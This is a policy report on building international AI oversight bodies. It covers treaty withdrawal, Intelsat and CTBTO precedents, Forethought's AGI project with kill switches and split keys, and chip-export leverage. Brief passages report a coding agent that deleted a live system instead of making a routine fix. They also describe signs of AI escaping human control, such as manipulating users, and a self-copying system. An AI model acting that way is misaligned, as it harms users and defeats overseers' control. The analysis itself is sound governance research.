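Treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. Some also name states that must ratify, which is why the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force. Helfer points out that such a clause can give a named state a second veto, because lawyers can assume that the treaty ends if that state later withdraws. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, by contrast, a treaty survives even if its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect.

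A threshold based on shares can have the same effect without naming any country. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could enter into force only after ratification by developed countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States, with 36 per cent, rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization.

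If the AI inspectorate could start only once states with 55 per cent of the 50 largest data centres had joined, A, which has 30 of them, could block it. At 40 per cent, B and the smaller states could start without A, but A and B together could still block it. States have a good reason to want a high threshold, since it protects them from accepting limits that their main rivals escape. The founders could divide the treaty so that work on testing methods begins when 15 states have ratified, but the duty to admit inspectors begins only when both A and B have joined.

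States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force or before their legislatures have ratified it. The world trade agreement of 1947 worked this way for 47 years, because the US Congress never approved the organisation that was meant to run it. Provisional application is easy to end, usually by giving notice that the state won't become a party, but it can create real obligations. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had applied provisionally but never ratified. Provisional application would let an AI body start work years earlier, though cautious governments would now check what obligations they were taking on.

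### Sharing out a departed member's duties

A treaty can say in advance who takes over when a member leaves, so that the others don't have to negotiate this during a crisis. Dues are the simplest part. The 28 per cent rise in the other members' dues after A leaves could come in three equal steps, with a reserve covering the gap. The gap would be about $15 million in the first year and $7 million in the second, which a reserve of $25 million could cover.

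Buildings and equipment are harder to share out. When Britain left the European Union, the EU's medicines agency had to move from London to Amsterdam, but it still owed about £500 million on a London lease that ran until 2039. An English court ruled in 2019 that the agency couldn't cancel the lease, so it sublet the offices. An AI body that kept its computers or its only copy of inspection records in a leading AI state could lose them if that state left, which would do much more harm than an unwanted lease. It should keep copies of its records elsewhere and agree beforehand which other member would host its work.

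### Can one American government bind the next?

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but it doesn't say who can end one. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and others sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power. Presidents have since left treaties on their own authority. In January 2026, Trump put the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992, on his list of exits without asking the Senate first. Senate approval therefore gives an AI treaty little protection against a hostile president, although requiring it makes the treaty much harder to join.

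Congress can pass a law against leaving a treaty, but presidents may dispute it. In 2019 Congress required the government to give it 120 days' warning before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. The 2023 law protecting NATO membership is stronger, but nobody has tested it in court. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress reserved the country's right to leave with a year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current financial year. In its latest withdrawal, the United States gave a year's notice but did not pay the dues.

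Laws that forbid funding bind later governments more tightly than laws that promise it. Laws that were then about two decades old stopped Barack Obama from paying UNESCO. A promise to pay is weaker because no Congress can oblige a later one to approve the money, and even approved money may not be paid. In August 2025 Trump moved to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign spending that Congress had already approved, including money for international organisations, and the following month the Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion.

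Legislatures elsewhere can have more control. In October 2016, South Africa's government gave a year's notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval, and the government cancelled the withdrawal. The notice period mattered here too, because with only four months' notice South Africa would have left three days before the judgment.

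A law regulating AI companies might give American supporters of an international AI body more lasting protection than a law about US membership. If Congress required frontier developers to submit to outside testing, that requirement would remain until Congress repealed it, even if a president withdrew from the body. But the president would still choose the officials responsible for enforcing the requirement, and they could decide not to enforce it.

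## Can membership be made worth keeping for a leading AI state?

A government that wants to leave an AI body will hesitate if its country would lose something valuable by leaving. In the invented example, the leading AI state's new government considers AI half as dangerous as the old one did, and leaving would save the state $47 million a year. To keep it as a member, the other members would have to offer benefits worth at least that much a year and be able to withdraw them if it left.

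### What could the others withhold?

A benefit can keep a state in an institution only if the other members could and would withdraw it if the state left, and the state couldn't easily replace it. The table gives a rough judgement of seven candidate benefits.

| Benefit | Could the others withhold it? | Does the United States need it? | Does China need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and incident reports | Yes, but often they would not want to | Somewhat | Somewhat |
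| Assurance about a rival's conduct | Yes, if the rival closes its sites | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced chips | Partly | Yes, though its firms design most of them | Yes |
| Computing power | Yes | Little | Yes, while chips are scarce |
| Access to frontier models | Not American ones | No | Little |
| Profits from a joint project | Yes | Only if they are very large | Only if they are very large |
| Safety certificates | Yes | Its exporters might | Its exporters might |

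Withholding test results from non-members would often be foolish. If inspectors found that an American model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would have to warn the developer whether or not the United States was a member, because the developer would have to fix the model. Access to models and computing power would also give the United States little reason to join or stay, since an AI body would probably get most of both from American firms.

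Safety certificates are more promising. If 40 countries barred uncertified models from their markets, American developers would have a reason to lobby for the United States to stay in the body that issued the certificates. But Washington might threaten tariffs instead, since it already treats some foreign AI rules as unfair burdens on its companies. The body might also agree to certify an American company after the United States had left, in which case the certificate would keep the company tied to the body without keeping the United States in it.

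The body can make a profit only if it has something to sell, and investors may be able to earn profits elsewhere. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that people and institutions around the world buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI, within rules set by governments. Countries could then share in the profits without joining an organisation.

### How Intelsat tied money, votes and use together

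The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, sold its members satellite communications that they used every day. A small group of governments founded it in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network, and by the late 1990s it had more than 140 members.

Intelsat recalculated each member's share every year from its use of the satellites over the previous 180 days, according to the OECD. The share determined how much capital the member had to provide, how much it earned in return, and how many votes it had on the board that ran the business. If a country's use grew from 2 to 3 per cent of the total, it normally had to buy another 1 per cent of Intelsat, and its votes and income rose to match. Tying shares to use worked because members wanted the service, but a state facing AI inspections might not want them.

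Most governments invested in Intelsat through state telephone companies. The United States had no such company, so Congress created a private one, Comsat, in 1962. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of Comsat, the public owned the rest, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. No other founding country used a private company, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors. Comsat managed the satellite system for Intelsat's first 15 years.

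The United States could have built the network alone, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives two reasons it didn't. Washington wanted a quick success in space after the Soviet Union put the first person there, and it hoped to win over developing countries before they turned communist. The likely alternative, a network owned by the dominant American telephone company, AT&T, would have served mainly rich countries and done little for either aim.

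These motives made the United States willing to share control, though not to give it up. It started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

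European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted the American majority because the 1964 agreements were temporary and the United States had promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and gradually took management away from Comsat.

### The member that licensed the competition

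In November 1984 Ronald Reagan decided that the national interest required satellite systems to compete with Intelsat. Intelsat's treaty allowed members to object to any rival system that would do it "significant economic harm". In the legal history *Communication Breakdown?*, Katkin (2005) thinks Intelsat probably could not enforce an objection against a determined member. Every member except the United States supported a resolution urging governments not to take part in rival transatlantic systems. American regulators approved one anyway, and its owner, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988.

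Comsat's share of Intelsat was only 23 per cent by 1985, but roughly half of all Intelsat traffic began or ended in the United States, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. This gave the United States more leverage through access to its market than through its vote. By 1999 Intelsat owned 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in high orbit, and undersea fibre-optic cables had taken much of its telephone business.

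Intelsat's own managers came to want privatisation. They complained that decisions were slow, competitors could watch them being made, and raising capital was hard. The United States led the campaign to privatise, and the members voted for it in 1999. In March 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to shut Intelsat out of much of the American market if it missed a series of deadlines. Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company in July 2001, and private investors bought the company for $5 billion in 2005. A small treaty organisation remains to make sure that poor countries keep their connections, but it owns no satellites.

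The United States therefore ended Intelsat as a public body without withdrawing from it. Membership had been valuable because nobody else offered the same service worldwide, and the United States, the strongest member, allowed others to offer it. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* uses Intelsat as one of its cases in arguing that institutions with more competition are more willing to make fundamental changes. Callers may well have gained from the competition. Competition would be a greater risk for an AI body that issued safety certificates, because developers could take their models to the least demanding certifier.

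Losing its majority may not be why the United States turned against Intelsat. It stayed for almost three decades after 1973, and Reagan's government favoured competition in many industries at home. Two of the original American motives also came from the Cold War, which had ended by the time the members voted to privatise.

### A project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to AI. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposal is a work in progress, and its author has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it.

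The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would ban the largest training runs outside the project. Investors would receive equity, meaning ownership shares that pay a part of the profits:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them.
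- Countries that follow the project's rules, including non-members, would share 10 per cent.
- Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only governments could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. That means six of the nine founders, so any four could block a major decision.

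However, the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two-thirds of the votes and omits the founders' test. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent, almost everything the other founders hold. But if the project counts only shares that can vote, and the 23 per cent is either still unsold or all owned by companies, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision by itself.

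Washington could try to run a frontier AI project alone, so it would need a reason to join an international one. Forethought suggests that other countries could share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or build a rival project. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

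### What would be left if the majority holder quit?

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause and does not say whether a departing state would lose its equity. An American departure would leave a large funding gap. The 10 per cent reserved for rule-abiding countries appears to be free, so even if all the other shares were sold, the remaining investors would hold only 38 per cent. They would have to raise their payments by 137 per cent to replace the American money. Forethought thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by 2030, and on a project of that size the gap would be about $580 billion.

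Half the project's computing power would be in the United States. The possible contractors Forethought names (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American-owned.

The proposal has two safeguards against an American takeover. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The founders would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and divide the key so that six of the nine had to cooperate to unlock them. A standard method for dividing a key gives each holder one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, just as a straight line takes two. The key is the value at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and five points reveal nothing about it. The other eight founders could therefore unlock the model without the United States, which would need at least five of them to unlock it.

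These safeguards would protect a finished model better than they would protect the project. The American engineers who had trained the model would know how to train another. A data centre also has to decrypt a model to run it, so the host government might be able to copy the model unless the chips kept the weights secret. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own chips, but then no other founder could switch off the American ones.

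If the United States left the project and trained its own frontier models, it would break the project's rules, and the members would be expected to exclude it from all AI-related trade. That would hurt American companies, but it would also cut the members off from the world's most advanced AI industry. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would not be a founding member, because Forethought wants to leave room for China to join.

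### Chips in exchange for regulation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead proposes rewarding good regulation with access to chips, through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each country regulated its frontier developers properly, and members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could regain access by improving its rules.

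Chips have two advantages as an excludable benefit. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the important steps in making them. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long, whereas it could take a one-off payment and then leave.

Belfield expects the system to develop in stages. Governments would first register each chip and record who was responsible for it as it changed hands, with random audits to catch smuggling. Later chips could confirm their location by answering a coded message. A chip 8,000 kilometres further away than its owner claimed would take at least 50 milliseconds longer to reply, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Chips could also need a regularly renewed digital licence and would slow down or stop without it. Members would refuse exports to countries outside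 the scheme only after that.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and attempts to build independent supply chains. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent a club that decides who may have advanced technology, as many countries resent the nuclear treaty. China would probably be hostile, though he points out that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access to chips that American export controls now block.

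The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales, so part of the idea is familiar. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that in May 2025 the US withdrew a rule that had linked access to chips with verifiable compliance. A new administration did this within months of taking office, and no other government had a vote.

The agreement would be easiest to enforce against its smaller members. If the Netherlands left and began selling its chip-making machines to anyone, the others could cut off the American parts those machines contain. If Taiwan left, its factories would eventually run short of Dutch machines and American design software. In both cases the remaining members would suffer too, but they would have a credible threat.

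If the United States left, the other four would have to stop making chips for American companies or stop selling them equipment, and would lose their biggest customers. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American military support, and Belfield doubts they could replace it if the United States threatened to withdraw it. The United States could meanwhile sell American-designed chips to countries that had failed the agency's checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that shared export controls seem hard to protect against a country that later breaks the agreement.

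Digital licences could change this if the international agency issued them. American data centres would then begin to fail some time after the United States left, even if few other states supported the agency. For that reason, no American government is likely to agree to them.

### Keeping the strongest member without obeying it

Under each of these proposals, the United States may leave a body whose terms restrain it, but terms attractive enough to keep it in may let it control the body.

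The terms that make Forethought's draft treaty attractive to the United States also weaken its enforcement. Enforcing the project's rules counts as a major decision and needs two-thirds of the votes. With 52 per cent, the United States could block any enforcement action, whether against itself or another country, though it might need other members' votes to pass one. The other members would have some influence over when to release a model, but no legal way to stop the United States from cheating.

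The political scientist Krasner studied disputes over radio frequencies and telecommunications. He argued that all the countries involved did better with common rules than without them, but that the terms of those rules depended mainly on who had the most power. On this view, a smaller American share of influence in an AI body would be unrealistic.

Intelsat offers a partial solution, because its founders gave the United States more control at the start than later. That bargain worked when everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. Forethought points out that the bargain would be harder to repeat if the United States expected its lead in AI to grow, since the country would then gain from waiting. A promise to give up votes in ten years would also depend on a later government keeping it.

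Spreading a joint laboratory's facilities across member states would not reduce American votes, but it would make an American threat to leave less frightening. If the laboratory had ten data centres of equal size, with five in the United States and five elsewhere, the other members would lose half their computing power after an American exit instead of all of it. The United States would also lose the use of the five centres abroad. This arrangement would be more expensive than building wherever electricity is cheapest, and it would not help an inspectorate, whose sites are wherever companies have built them.

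Benefits could also grow the longer a state stays a member. Suppose the body credits the leading AI state with $20 million for each year it stays and cancels the balance if it leaves. The new government that saves $47 million a year by leaving would save $188 million over a four-year term, and the balance would not exceed that until the tenth year. If the body opened at the start of 2027, the balance would be only about $40 million when the next US president took office.

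If the state paid a $150 million deposit on joining, the balance would reach $190 million by then, just enough to make leaving unprofitable. But a cautious government might refuse to join on those terms. The body would also have to keep the balance whenever the state left, because a state that could take the money with it would have no further reason to stay.

### Knowing what the rival is doing

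A leading AI state can test its own models, build its own data centres and buy most of the chips it wants, but it can't reliably learn on its own what its main rival is doing. Spies and satellites help, and Belfield notes that the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on such methods because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. But while satellites can be used to find a large data centre, they can't be used to determine whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

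The table gives invented values for a government that is deciding whether to pause development of a risky model.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government pauses | 10 | −20 |
| Government races | 6 | −5 |

The government would rather pause if its rival does, but pausing alone would be a disaster. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival will pause. Pausing is worth −2 on average and racing is worth 1.6, so it races. If inspectors could tell it beforehand whether the rival was pausing, it would pause whenever the rival did and race otherwise, for an average of 4. That is 2.4 more than it gets without inspections, even if they don't change the rival's behaviour. The gain would probably be larger, since a rival that knows its restraint will be seen and matched has a better reason to pause.

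Now suppose racing ahead of a paused rival is worth 12 instead of 6. The government would race whatever the inspectors found, so their reports would be worth nothing to it. Verified assurance can therefore keep a state in the institution if it fears a dangerous race, but not if it expects to win.

The secretariat would not need to enforce the loss of this benefit. If the United States closed its data centres to inspectors, China would very likely close its own, as state B did after state A in the invented inspectorate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an agreement based on this kind of reciprocity. States would add secure hardware to many of their AI chips and use it to show each other that they were following agreed rules. The hardware would not prevent violations, but a state that stopped proving its compliance could expect the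 others to do the same.

Reciprocity has failed before. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States withheld much of its own data in return, and Russia never resumed inspections. Retaliation also punishes every other country that felt safer because of the inspections.

Neither Forethought's project nor Belfield's agency would likely provide this benefit at first. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, and Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such bodies could tell the United States a great deal about British or Japanese data centres, but it worries much more about Chinese ones.

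The United States and China could also inspect each other without a wider organisation, and their new dialogue might one day lead to that. An international secretariat would have to offer something the two can't easily arrange between themselves, and the best candidate is inspectors from other countries. A Chinese official who would refuse to let American agents into a data centre might admit a team from Singapore and Brazil, provided the team reported only whether China was following the rules and took away no technical secrets.

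## What could an AI body do without the United States or China?

China might one day admit inspectors from Singapore or Brazil, but it might also refuse everyone, and so might the United States. If both did, the remaining countries would have money, scientists and a large market, but very little of the industry they wanted to oversee. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. Limits on computing power would therefore cover about 85 per cent of it if China stayed out, 25 per cent if the United States did, and 10 per cent if both did.

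### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 (Medalia, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2014). Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. By July 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to a fact sheet from the CTBTO (2026), the organisation the signatories set up to prepare for the treaty to take effect.

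CTBTO has been preparing for 30 years, partly by running a worldwide monitoring network. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of stations working at the end of 2025.

| Type of station | What it picks up | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, as a back-up | 110 | 120 |
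| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 |
| Total | | 293 | 321 |

Within hours of a suspected explosion, the CTBTO tells every signatory where and when it happened and how large it was. Its monitoring network detected all of North Korea's declared tests, although North Korea never signed the treaty.

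The CTBTO had 325 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. It counts a euro as a dollar to reach a total of $139.3 million, which members froze for 2026. DiNanno's *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, published during the Biden years, put the American payment at $29 million a year, or about a fifth of the budget. The US government had requested slightly more for fiscal year 2014, $31 million plus a special contribution of $1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013).

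US funding has been unreliable and restricted. The United States lost its vote in the organisation in 2007 because it had run up $38 million in unpaid dues since 2002 (The Washington Times, 2007). Congress now lets American money support the monitoring network but not the organisation's other work. This restriction dates from a defence law for fiscal year 2018, and in June 2026 a congressman proposed repealing it (Foster, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

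American policy towards the treaty has become more hostile. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. The following month a UN committee voted 168 to 1 for a resolution calling for the treaty to enter into force, with only the United States against, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). DiNanno is now the State Department's top arms control official. In March 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported him as saying that preparations for underground tests were under way, while Defense Daily quoted him telling senators that the government had made "no decision" on what a testing programme would look like.

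Even so, the United States probably still pays its dues. The CTBTO collected about 84 per cent of its dues for 2025, down from about 95 per cent the year before. If a member owing a fifth of the total had paid nothing, the rate could not have been above 80 per cent. DiNanno's article helps explain why a hostile government might keep paying. He called the organisation's thinking outdated, but he wanted to attach conditions to the network's funding rather than end that funding, and he accepted that the network might have some value to the US military.

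Russia has behaved similarly. It finished the last of its 32 monitoring facilities weeks after revoking its ratification and still sends the data to Vienna, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in late 2026. Governments that reject a treaty's obligations may still want the information that comes with it. But host countries can also withhold data. DiNanno writes that Russia shut down a station in 2019 after a missile accident, and that the State Department found that China often blocked data from its stations.

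CTBTO's other weakness is that its equipment is slowly deteriorating. Much of it is old, and the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, has warned that the frozen budget threatens its upkeep. In 2025 members let CTBTO keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus, mostly for the stations. The EU has also asked for contingency plans in case dues remain unpaid.

### Explosions cross borders

The network works without the nine missing states because a large nuclear explosion sends signals across borders through the ground, sea and air. It can detect a blast equal to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth, a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd told Kommersant that this threshold is half what the designers planned, but that the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

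For smaller explosions, the treaty relies on inspections at the suspected site, and nobody can order one before the treaty takes effect. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020, a dispute that inspectors might have settled. China denies the test, and the monitoring data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

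Almost all AI development happens below the equivalent of that threshold. Even an outsider who knows how much electricity a data centre uses can't tell how capable its next model will be, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model on the same chips.

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that an AI system operating outside human control might leave, and rate each for how easy it is to observe and how much it would reveal. Five are easy to observe and five would be highly revealing, but only two are both. One is conversations, published by users, in which a system disobeys or manipulates them. The other is output that goes far beyond what a task needs. Outsiders cannot see the most revealing records, such as a company's internal logs.

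Both of the good traces come from systems that people already use, so an outside monitor would learn little about a model that a company was still training or used only in-house. With nuclear weapons, the trace usually comes before deployment, because a country tests a new design first.

### Kyoto had the law but not the emissions

The Kyoto Protocol shows what can happen when a treaty takes effect without the most important country. The United States refused to ratify it, but the other parties brought it into force in February 2005. It limited emissions only for developed countries, so China, which soon became the largest emitter, had no limit either.

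The countries that kept their Kyoto targets for 2008 to 2012 met them as a group, some by buying credits from abroad, but world emissions kept rising. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, left in 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused new targets for 2013 to 2020, and the countries that accepted them produced only about 15 per cent of world emissions. The hypothetical AI inspectorate could still visit a similar share of data centres, eight of 50, after both leading AI states had shut it out.

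Kyoto's members complied with its rules, but those rules covered too little of the problem. CTBTO monitors nearly the whole world but has no power to enforce. An AI body without the United States and China would risk ending up like Kyoto, because AI development probably produces too few signals that outsiders can detect for the body to match CTBTO's coverage. Kyoto did require countries to work out how to measure emissions and trade permits, and later schemes reused those methods. An AI body could similarly develop testing methods for later institutions to use.

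### Function by function

The table gives a judgement of what would remain of each function.

| Function | One leading AI state absent | Both absent |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Nearly all of it | Most of it, from public evidence |
| Incident reporting | Little about accidents inside the absent state | Incidents that affect members |
| Testing | Released models, and unreleased ones from the state that stayed | Released models, and any others that firms volunteer |
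| Standards | Nearly all of it | Useful if members' markets are large |
| Verification | Little, since the other state would probably close its sites too | Members' own sites |
| Joint development | Strong with the United States, harder with China alone | Possible, probably behind the frontier |
| Emergency response | Warnings, and action in member states | The same, with later warnings |

China's absence would do little to hinder testing as long as its companies kept publishing their models' weights. Many of the best Chinese developers do this, so a tester anywhere can download a model, remove its safeguards and see what it can do. The absence of the United States would be a bigger problem, because the leading American models run on their developers' servers and outsiders normally reach them through a paid service. The developer can change the model or close the tester's account, and the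 model's safeguards can hide abilities that someone who stole the weights could use.

Incident reporting has a similar limit. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 case in which an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug fix. The agent instead deleted the whole live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Customers in any country could have reported the outage, but only the company could explain it. Members can reduce this problem by requiring foreign companies to report serious incidents as a condition of doing business, as the EU already does for the most capable general-purpose models.

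In an emergency, the body could warn its members, share fixes for software that an AI system was exploiting, and ask governments to disconnect machines on their territory. It could not make a company in California or Hangzhou switch off a model. Defending the targets may be enough against a cyberattack, but it would not be enough against a system that could keep copying itself to computers outside the member states.

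### What the middle powers hold

Middle powers have more influence over how companies sell AI than over how they build it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks if they want to sell in the EU, wherever they trained the model. If an American developer made $4 billion a year in profit from an AI body's members, it would probably accept $100 million in testing costs and a one-month delay to each sale, which would cost it about $330 million more. But it might leave the market if the members demanded its training secrets.

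Companies sometimes withhold products from a market because of its regulations. In 2024, Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Threatening to exclude developers from a market is therefore most effective when many countries apply the same modest test, because a developer can skip one difficult market more easily than 40.

Chip-making equipment would provide less leverage than it appears to. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands already refuses to sell those machines to China, so it can't threaten to cut China off. If it threatened to cut off the United States, it would be threatening an ally that supplies some of the machines' parts. A cutoff would also take effect slowly, since factories could keep using the machines they had until those needed repairs.

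Member governments have a legal right to enter data centres on their soil, whoever owns the building. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users in a country, while the cost of training it doesn't depend on where the users are. American companies therefore have a good reason to serve European customers from Europe but none to train models there. Inspectors could check how a model was running and whether someone had stolen its weights, but they would seldom have access to the next model during training.

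Testing expertise is the least confrontational source of influence. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased American models by agreement with their developers, who get expert feedback in return. A body with some of the world's best testers might keep this kind of access after a government withdrew, because the agreement is with the company. However, the US government could still tell American companies to stop cooperating.

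### A frontier laboratory for the "bridge powers"

Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, propose that countries without a leading developer build frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their blueprint in November 2025. It defines "AI bridge powers" as countries that have significant talent, data and computing power but are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. It doesn't name them, but Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), a similar proposal for a public-private laboratory, mentions Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

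The partnership would have a few core research sites, fewer than one per member. Countries could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and get access to the models in proportion to what they contribute. Some could join only as research partners. Abecassis and colleagues project the following costs, in billions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
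| Leading computer cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These are costs for one run or one cluster, and a leading laboratory may need several a year. The training figures also exclude salaries. The blueprint also cites much higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive of $5 billion to $10 billion for a training run by 2026.

The paper argues that the plan is feasible because the EU has already committed more than €20 billion to public computing, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the bridge powers, because it includes people who grew up in Canada or India and now work for American companies. The partnership would have to persuade them to move.

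The plan looks harder when compared with the largest companies' spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a total of about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend an amount equal to the EU's €20 billion in less than two weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of the companies' money pays for machines that serve customers, whereas the partnership would mainly need to train models. If twenty countries shared the cost, they could buy the projected leading cluster of 2028 for about $1 billion each.

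The growth in costs is a bigger obstacle than the initial cost. The blueprint assumes that the price of a leading cluster rises by 90 per cent a year, which is not outlandish given that the four companies' planned investment rose by 77 per cent in 2026. If the trend continued, the leading cluster would cost about $74 billion in 2030, or $3.7 billion for each of the 20 countries, and their payments would have to keep rising after that. Parliaments that balk at a small yearly fee for CERN are unlikely to agree to this unless the models bring in money or the fear of dependence grows much stronger.

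Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership doesn't have to match American spending. It could pursue new methods, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral did when they got fairly close to the frontier for less money. It could also specialise in reliable systems for hospitals, governments and armies. But Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek and Mistral performed below the frontier. Their plan is reasonable for a good laboratory, but it supports a weaker claim than the blueprint's main one, that the partnership can produce frontier models.

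The partnership would still depend on the United States because, as the blueprint's notes acknowledge, it would train its models on chips that American companies design and sell. A US government that wanted to punish the members could block new chips as well as access to American models. The partnership would give members some protection, since they would keep the chips and models they already had, but those would age quickly.

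The laboratory might both help and harm safety. It would give an international AI body a model that its testers could study without asking a company's permission, but it would also add another developer to the race, one whose members hoped to catch up.

### Starting with fewer members

If the missing states' consent is years away, the others can start with the work that doesn't need it. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, argues that governments can set up a new body quickly if they first agree on what it must do. The official cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the 1973 oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to combat money laundering. China became an observer at the task force in 2005 and a full member in 2007, so a small body can leave room for a major power and eventually persuade it to join.

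Both examples are imperfect models for an AI body without the United States, because the United States helped found them. The International Criminal Court is a closer match. It opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia, and it has convicted warlords from countries that joined it or accepted its authority. But the United States has imposed sanctions on its judges and prosecutors, which shows that a power outside an institution can also act against it.

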